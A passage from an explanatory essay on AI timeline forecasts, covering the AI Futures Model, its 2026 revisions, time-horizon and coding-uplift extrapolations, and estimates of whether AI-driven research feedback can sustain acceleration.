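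The corrections, together with changes inspired mostly by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the largest change was accounting for diminishing returns, which added a 13-month delay. In the original model, AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, because the model didn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

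The forecasters also admitted that a widely shared graph of their prediction did not come from the model, and that the code that drew it contained a separate error. They agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the next model. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad.

They replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they should be much harder for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon. With α at 10%, its first doubling would take about 16 years. This makes the curve consistent, but the forecast then depends on how fast the doubling time is shrinking at today's horizon, which can hardly be estimated from 11 noisy data points.

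The forecasters' main argument for superexponential growth in time horizons was conceptual. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If building such an AI takes only a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They now thought that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth.

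The argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it does not show when doublings start to get easier. The forecasters acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that their curve accelerates too early. They tried other curves but found no equally simple one that fit his intuitions better.

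The AI 2027 forecasters agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to spend years in law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to build the model, but it does not make one curve more likely than another.

### How the AI Futures Model works

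The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of December, covers the whole path to superintelligence in one simulation. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff while using 5% of its compute. The AC is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder because it does not have to be as fast or as compute-efficient.

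The simulation uses the same equations for all three of its stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human help.

The forecasters enter the leading company's expected compute and human staff for each year. Both grow more slowly in later years, as chip production, investment, energy and recruitment reach limits. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.

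The model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The forecasters plot the historical trend against effective compute instead of dates and extend it to the required horizon. If the next doubling of the time horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after it takes dτ, then d²τ and so on. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and superexponential if d is below 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

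A separate S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the level required for an Automated Coder. The forecasters chose its slope to match their estimate of current coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With Lifland's median settings, the model gives a speedup of only about 1.1x for software research as a whole at the end of 2025.

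The model then adjusts coding labour and experiment compute for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of coders raises effective coding labour by only about 40%. It combines the adjusted inputs in the same kind of constant-elasticity formula used in the debate about compute bottlenecks to get X, the amount of useful experimentation the company gets done. At the median elasticity of substitution, 0.87, experiment compute limits the speed-up that even unlimited coding labour can achieve. The forecasters were very unsure how large this maximum speed-up was, and their 90% interval ran from 2x to about 200x.

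Research taste, written Q here, is the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. It multiplies the value of everything in X, so software efficiency S follows

dS/dt = S^(1−β) Q X.

The model is the feedback equation with a more detailed account of research effort. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. It also assumes that AI's research taste improves as a power of effective compute, and that AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own.

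There is little evidence on research taste. A survey of 12 people supports the assumption that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of research by about the same factor, at least within the human range. Extending the rule to an AI nine standard deviations above the median implies research choices about 50 times as good, which nobody can check. The model eventually slows this growth as taste approaches a limit. It leaves out the possibility that researchers may have to keep running experiments to maintain their taste, since what they learned on small models may not apply to larger ones.

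### Correlated inputs and sensitivity

The Monte Carlo simulation correlates some of these parameters, so if coding ability improves quickly in a simulated run, research taste usually does too. Parameters that make automation powerful speed up progress before and after coding is automated, so early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs.

The assumed slowdown in compute growth strengthens this link. On the model's website, with the default settings of the time, a takeoff that started in January 2040 took four years and two months. Changing the current doubling time instead, so that the Automated Coder arrived at about the same date, gave the same result. The later start matters because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo was not sure this part of the model was correct, and thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have built up vast amounts of compute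 for AI to use.

The predicted date of the Automated Coder is most sensitive to the current doubling time, the horizon required and d. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing d alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR considers the model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification, so most of the 33 parameters probably matter much less than d.

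The required horizon is also disputed. Lifland estimated it at roughly 125 years of human work. A METR researcher objected that even three years seemed like far more than AI would need before experiments and taste, rather than coding, became the limit on research. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too high and used a lower number.

Takeoff speed is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. It also depends on β, on how much a shortage of experimental compute slows research, and on how good AI's research taste already is when AI automates coding. No series of measurements comparable to METR's exists for any of these.

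### Where the five years came from

To compare the old and new models, the forecasters ran each once with Lifland's median parameters. The old model with superexponential growth predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
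| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

The second row combines diminishing returns, which the April model did not include, with smaller speed-ups from early AI. Fixing the interpolation error accounted for about half of the reduction in early speed-ups. The third row reflects a new judgement about future investment and hiring.

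New data mainly affect the first row. Time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly since April than the old median parameters implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the delay. The comparison excludes the 50% time horizon, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. So at most about an eighth of the five-year delay came from new data on AI progress. The forecasters say that their modelling improvements changed their views more than the new evidence did.

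Changes to the model caused a five-year revision, which is a reason for caution about the April intervals. Those simulations varied the parameters thousands of times, but every run left out diminishing returns and experiment compute. Most of the old model's probability falls well before the new model's median, and the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old median.

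The forecasters' personal views changed less. From April to December, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2030 to mid-2032, though the April medians were for the superhuman coder and the December ones for the slightly easier Automated Coder. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains.

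### Whether better taste is enough

The new model also gives a slower takeoff. To test whether the feedback loop could sustain itself, the forecasters considered what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved, with no additional compute or coding labour.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency produces m doublings of taste. Then Q grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). For taste to double, S has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m), so each doubling of taste takes

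b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if b is below 1, which requires m to be greater than β. The ratio m/β therefore does the job that r does in the simpler models.

At Lifland's median values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so b is about 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about five times as long as the first. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, b was about 0.7, so the tenth doubling would have taken 4% as long as the first.

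In the simulation, successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. That 17% rises to 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, so the correlations matter a lot to anyone mainly worried about early dates.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference from the old takeoff model to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Its forecasters looked at how fast AI had gone from ordinary to expert human level on a range of other skills, and assumed that taste would improve similarly. If taste improved about 27% more per doubling of effective compute than they assumed, the median run would reach the threshold. Evidence from other skills can hardly rule out an error of that size.

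Takeoff can still happen when b is above 1, because the full simulation also lets compute grow and AI coders improve. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of runs go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. Compute growth makes the slowest takeoffs less common than in the old model, which held compute fixed.

### Exponential and superexponential dates

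Kokotajlo tested how much his forecast depended on the superexponential curve. With his settings, the model predicts an Automated Coder in 2029. Changing d alone, to 1, moves the date to 2034. Lifland's forecast is more sensitive to d because he requires a longer horizon. With his default settings on the website, raising d to 0.99 moved the date to January 2040.

A fast current pace can offset the delay that comes from assuming exponential rather than superexponential growth. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to during 2024 and 2025, Kokotajlo's exponential version reaches an Automated Coder in 2030. But a faster recent pace does not show that growth is superexponential. He noted that other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially.

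Kokotajlo preferred another explanation. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a very small share of training compute. They could not keep expanding it at the same rate once it took up most of that compute, so he expected progress to slow again. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the time horizon had begun its final climb towards infinity. Both explanations fit the same few years of data but lead to very different forecast dates.

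### Adjustments outside the model

Neither forecaster adopted the simulation's output as his own forecast. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He thought undiscovered mistakes were more likely to make the model's forecast too early than too late, as they had in April, and that a shortage of good training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His final 10th percentile was mid-2027.

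That range extends from 5 years before the median to more than 50 years after it. The adjustment to the late end alone is 23 years, longer than the delay caused by setting d to 1 with Kokotajlo's parameters. Lifland based it on his judgement of how wrong the model might be, not on a calculation, and this is the only place where his forecast allows for errors in the equations themselves.

Kokotajlo moved his median one year later, to 2030, and widened the distribution on both sides. He kept a 6% chance that even by 2050 no AI would be able to do almost everything people can. His intuitive estimate was earlier than the model's, but he gave the model more weight. As a rough check, he extrapolated AI companies' revenue. If it kept growing 4.1x a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

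Both forecasters instead adjusted their takeoff forecasts toward a faster takeoff. Lifland raised the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, and companies' ability to switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Either factor could speed up a takeoff that research taste alone would not sustain.

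Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead of time horizons. Good uplift studies every six months would have given him a trend more directly relevant to the model, but nobody had run such a series. He also worried that METR would soon have to stop measuring time horizons, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test on people. He expected little useful evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than better parameter estimates.

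## 2026: new anchors and shifting dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, and each revision brought the dates forward. In April the forecasters responded to faster growth in time horizons. In August they added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. In November they concluded that their model had badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

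### Faster doublings and a lower requirement

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

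Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he requires of an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. An example shows how much each change matters. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, a year of work is 2,000 hours, and growth is exponential:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 5.5 months | Wait if each takes 4 months |
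|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling moves the forecast date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another 6. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about a year and a half, partly because doublings get shorter in his version of the model.

The measurement of Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives the model's 50% time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released two and a half months earlier had a time horizon of about five hours. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. METR had few tasks that take people so long, and for many of these it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. A trend fitted to many models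 is more reliable than any single measurement, but forecasters need the newest measurements to tell whether the trend has changed.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), therefore adds coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to time horizon. The forecasters prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about the level of uplift an Automated Coder would reach.

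An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If u is the present uplift, u* is the uplift at the Automated Coder and D is the doubling time of u − 1, the wait is

t = D log₂[(u* − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The quantity u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give these waits:

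| Present uplift | u − 1 doubles every 5 months | u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 9 months |

All four values of present uplift have some support. METR found 1.04x to 1.2x in a study published in February 2026, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April. Kokotajlo chose 2x partly because the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. The dates in the table run from May 2027 to April 2030, mostly because people disagree about how much AI helps programmers today. The target matters less, since using the full AI Futures Model's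 value of 32x would add less than four months.

The 3.5-month doubling time is also based on reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. Over that period, u − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters thought the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. They recalculated as if it had arrived on the date implied by the trend, which gave 3.5 months.

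Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this distorts the growth rate only if the bias is getting worse. The two surveys also differ in other ways. The 1.25x is a median for a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4x is a geometric mean. If a comparable September figure had been 1.5x, u − 1 would have grown only sixfold, and the adjusted doubling time would be almost 5 months, close to the value Kokotajlo chose. The wording may also affect the answers. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would not say that it makes them 1,100% more productive.

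One reader of the August update questioned the target, because uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the rest, uplift would be 20x, but a company that dismissed its programmers could not finish anything. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task.

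### From three anchors to one forecast

Three settings determine the full model's curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do: coding uplift today, how evenly task difficulty is spread, and the level of effective compute at which AI can replace all programmers. The time-horizon and revenue methods each supply the third setting directly. In the uplift method, the forecasters instead enter the current doubling time of u − 1 and solve for the compute level that fits it. Growth in u − 1 then looks exponential at first and speeds up as the Automated Coder approaches.

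For the revenue method, the forecasters fit the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They put the best score at 161 in August, rising 15 points a year, so the fit implies that revenue grows 10x a year. They expect growth to slow, so they use 5x to 7x. Each forecaster then guesses how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in this guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months. The fit also leaves out profit margins and how much compute the company uses to serve customers, both of which affect revenue.

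Each forecaster weights the three methods, with the most weight on uplift, and the program combines their distributions in those proportions. If the methods disagreed, the combined distribution would be much wider than any one of them. In this case they gave similar dates, so combining them adds little uncertainty. These are the dates for the Automated Coder after each forecaster's own adjustments:

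| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so small changes between versions may not mean much.

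### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same answer. He had guessed the parameters before calculating what they implied, so he thinks the agreement justifies a little more confidence.

His fourth check compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters count the scenario's Automated Coder as arriving 1.75 years after the scenario was published in April 2025. If real events move at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, the wait from publication is 1.75/p years. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

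Kokotajlo's argument has some force, because bad guesses could easily have produced dates several years apart. But several estimates improve on one only to the extent that their errors are independent. If three estimates each have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

s √((1 + 2ρ)/3).

With no correlation this is 0.58s. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.93s, and the three methods together are hardly better than one.

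The correlation is probably high. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may find a revenue target or an uplift target plausible because it fits that date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his. All three methods also use the same projections of compute and staff, which the forecasters had not updated since December, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates in the same direction.

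The comparison with *AI 2027* isn't fully independent either, because one of the things it tracks is AI's effect on the speed of software research. Its result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at 58% to 66% when averaged by category, but averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

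Agreement between people using the same methods would be stronger evidence than agreement among the three methods, but Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. Part of the difference comes from adjustments Lifland made outside the model, again to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of data. Those adjustments are also guesses, and the agreement among the methods doesn't support them.

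### Time to train the next model

Until August, software improvements in the AI Futures Model took effect as soon as researchers found them. The new version simulates the leading company's training runs, so an improvement makes AI more capable only after the company has trained a model with it. Ord had argued that this delay would prevent growth from reaching infinity at a finite date. If training takes two months and each model has to help design the next, a company can train at most six generations in a year, however many ideas its AI researchers have.

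The change slowed takeoff somewhat with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters and made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining time made almost no difference in their simulation, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the model. Halstead suspected that the model lacked other steps that AI cannot skip, so in a quarter of his runs he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. He also capped the length of this period in many runs, because the model still leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

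The forecasters also corrected an approximation in the model, which had treated current progress as being as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. If AI is already speeding up research, effective compute is growing faster than this implies, and each tenfold increase has lengthened time horizons by less than the forecasters had estimated. The old version therefore predicted an Automated Coder too early. Like the interpolation error in the April 2025 model, this mistake came from how the program represented AI's current contribution to research.

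### Time horizons late in 2026

By November, METR had a new set of tasks, some longer and more open-ended than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a target ten doublings away would be reached only four months sooner than under Kokotajlo's April estimate of 4 months per doubling.

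Public models now have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February. If both figures were on the same scale, the time horizon would have only slightly more than doubled in nine months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts more than a fivefold increase. The new tasks may be harder, or the estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high. Either way, a growth rate calculated from one number on the old scale and one on the new would be unreliable.

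Progress is also getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AI usually matches or beats the skilled people METR tested, so comparing AI with them no longer helps much in measuring further gains. Many of the remaining differences between AI and people are in work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

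These results matter for the forecasts because reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer. If skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to choosing a research direction, coding time horizons and coding uplift could reach their targets while research still depends on human judgement.

### Evidence on research taste

Forecasts of takeoff speed depend heavily on AI's research taste, which nobody had directly measured in 2025. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled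 about every three months since December 2025.

The AI Futures Project had already seen preliminary results from a taste evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts. Lifland responded by raising two of his parameters. The first is the rate at which AI moves up the range of human research taste as effective compute grows. The second is how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. The logarithm of taste grows in proportion to the first parameter times the logarithm of the second.

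In the December 2025 model, that growth had to be about 27% faster for improvements in taste alone to sustain an acceleration. The table uses the forecasters' August medians and keeps the December values for everything else:

| | Rate of climb | Top researcher compared with median | Taste growth compared with December | Each doubling of taste takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland in December | 2.1 | 3.7x | – | 21% longer than the last |
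| Lifland | 2.3 | 4x | 16% faster | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35x | 44% faster | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4x | 51% faster | 11% less time |

Lifland's revision closes more than half the gap between his estimate and the threshold, and the other two forecasters' estimates are past it. Whether the loop can sustain itself in this model therefore depends on modest differences between estimates of a quantity that researchers have only just begun to measure.

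*TasteVal* favours the faster estimates, but not by as much as its doubling time suggests. In the model, taste multiplies the value of a given set of experiments, whereas *TasteVal* measures how much compute AI saves in reaching a given result. Since extra experiments bring diminishing returns, doubling compute efficiency less than doubles research output. The tasks also had to be small enough to give to recruited experts. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI involved work closer to choosing a research direction, and it favours the slower estimates.

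### Forecasts by survey

Panels of forecasters have generally given later dates or lower probabilities than the AI Futures Project. In a survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. With such small panels, one or two different answers could have changed either figure noticeably. The survey was a pilot, also meant to find out which test results would change people's minds. For example, participants estimated how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027.

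The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) concerns a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An Automated Coder would have to replace people in only one of those occupations, so both sets of forecasts can be right if AI automates its own development long before it masters law or teaching. They conflict only if automated research would quickly produce the other skills, as the AI Futures Project expects.

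Recent forecasting records are some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of benchmark results are weak evidence about an event that a panel expects in more than 20 years.

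### The November revision

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and the forecasters then inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

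The group's new milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

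| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from filtering the August model's simulated runs. Also requiring that the acceleration was already 1.2x in May makes the date later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x by November is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7x.

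Filtering is the right response if the equations are correct and the forecasters only put too little probability on the fast runs, but such an unlikely observation is also evidence against the equations. Someone who had given the model an 80% chance of being right, and an acceleration this large a 30% chance if the model was wrong, would now give the model about a 35% chance of being right. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions, so the February date comes from the runs that remained after filtering, in a model that may need different equations.

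Others changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli objects that faster AI research at one company is not evidence about the next step, from superhuman research to expert ability at everything else, which may require data from fields where collection is slow. He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, which would also speed up progress.

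## September–November 2026: testing the threshold with company data

Most estimates of the feedback loop's strength are for a future in which AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data, some of it published by AI companies, to estimate the loop's strength while people still did much of the work. Their rough estimate was that the loop could not yet sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Two months later METR reported from inside Anthropic that progress there had about doubled in speed, which could be true even if the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

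### Three elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues follow a gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. Better efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves efficiency again. Each step has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if

r × η × κ > 1.

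Here r is the returns to research effort, η is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and κ is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If a 1% gain in efficiency eventually produces a further gain of more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last. The product ηκ plays the same role as the exponent c in Ho and Whitfill's condition, c × r > 1. But c described a fully automated workforce, while η covers only the help that AI gives now, so the condition that uses η can fail today and hold later.

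Like earlier researchers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, which is correct only if efficiency grows steadily. When progress is speeding up, efficiency growth lags behind the growth in effort, so the measured ratio falls below the true r. For example, if r is 1 and the growth rate of research effort suddenly doubles, the ratio is 0.5 until efficiency responds. The method is therefore least reliable when a takeoff might be starting, a case they leave for future work.

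Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these three inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This weighting is correct if companies buy the cheapest mix, because an input that takes 10% of the budget then adds 0.1% to research effort when it grows by 1%. If companies choose badly, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

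### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that efficiency grows 3x a year. They measure research effort by staff and experimental compute, which have each grown about 3x a year. They leave out compute for running AI researchers, because no company publishes what share of its spending goes to this and they think the share is still low. Research effort then grows 3x a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

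They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, so κ is also 6.5. The condition becomes

1 × η × 6.5 > 1, or η > 0.15.

Each extra index point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

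They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of η. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift in the spring of 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% a point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs.

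Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. An uplift of 2x gives only 4% a point. Even if 4x were accurate, it would overstate the effect on research, because faster staff still need compute for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6x, which gives 3% a point.

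People also disagree about how much uplift speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that 5x would be enough if uplift means staff work that much faster. If progress rises as a power of uplift, a 4x uplift would speed up progress by 1.3x on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8x on Greenblatt's.

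A second way to estimate η needs no survey. Cunningham and colleagues use older Epoch AI data to estimate that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers gives η. For η to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30%, and the entire budget if it is worth 15%. Companies probably spend a much smaller share, which supports the conclusion that the loop is below the threshold.

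### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold moves a long way within the range of published estimates. This table changes one growth rate at a time and keeps κ at 6.5:

| Growth rates | Productivity gain needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both 3x a year | 15% | 12x |
| Efficiency 10x a year | 7% | 3.2x |
| Efficiency 1.5x a year | 42% | 790x |
| Research effort 5x a year | 23% | 37x |

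If efficiency grows 10x a year, which was Ho's best guess in 2026, the reported 9% is above the threshold instead of below it. At about 7x a year, 9% would equal the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's estimate for small training runs as 1.5x a year, and at that rate no plausible uplift would reach the threshold.

Research effort could well be growing 5x a year by now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers took an average of 5% of research spending over that period, while their compute grew 100-fold and the other inputs grew at 3x a year, then total effort grew at a rate of about 4.5x a year. But the formula for r holds only when growth is steady, which it isn't during such a jump.

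Changing one number at a time also hides a connection between them. The product of κ and the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is the number of index points that better methods add each year. The threshold can therefore be written as

η > logarithmic growth of research effort / index points a year from better methods.

If algorithmic progress is 10x a year and κ is 6.5, better methods add 15 points a year. Training compute growing 5x a year would add another 10.5, for a total of 25.5. The frontier has risen only about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the estimates of algorithmic progress, κ and compute growth cannot all be right. Someone who raises the estimate of algorithmic progress has to lower κ or assume slower growth in compute.

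Fixing the total at 14 points a year avoids the contradiction. With research effort growing 3x a year, the threshold depends on how the 14 points divide:

| Assumption about compute | Points a year from better methods | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute hardly grew | 14 | 8% |
| Compute grew 5x, with a lower κ of 4.3 from single model families | 7 | 16% |
| Compute grew 5x, with κ at 6.5 | 3.5 | 31% |

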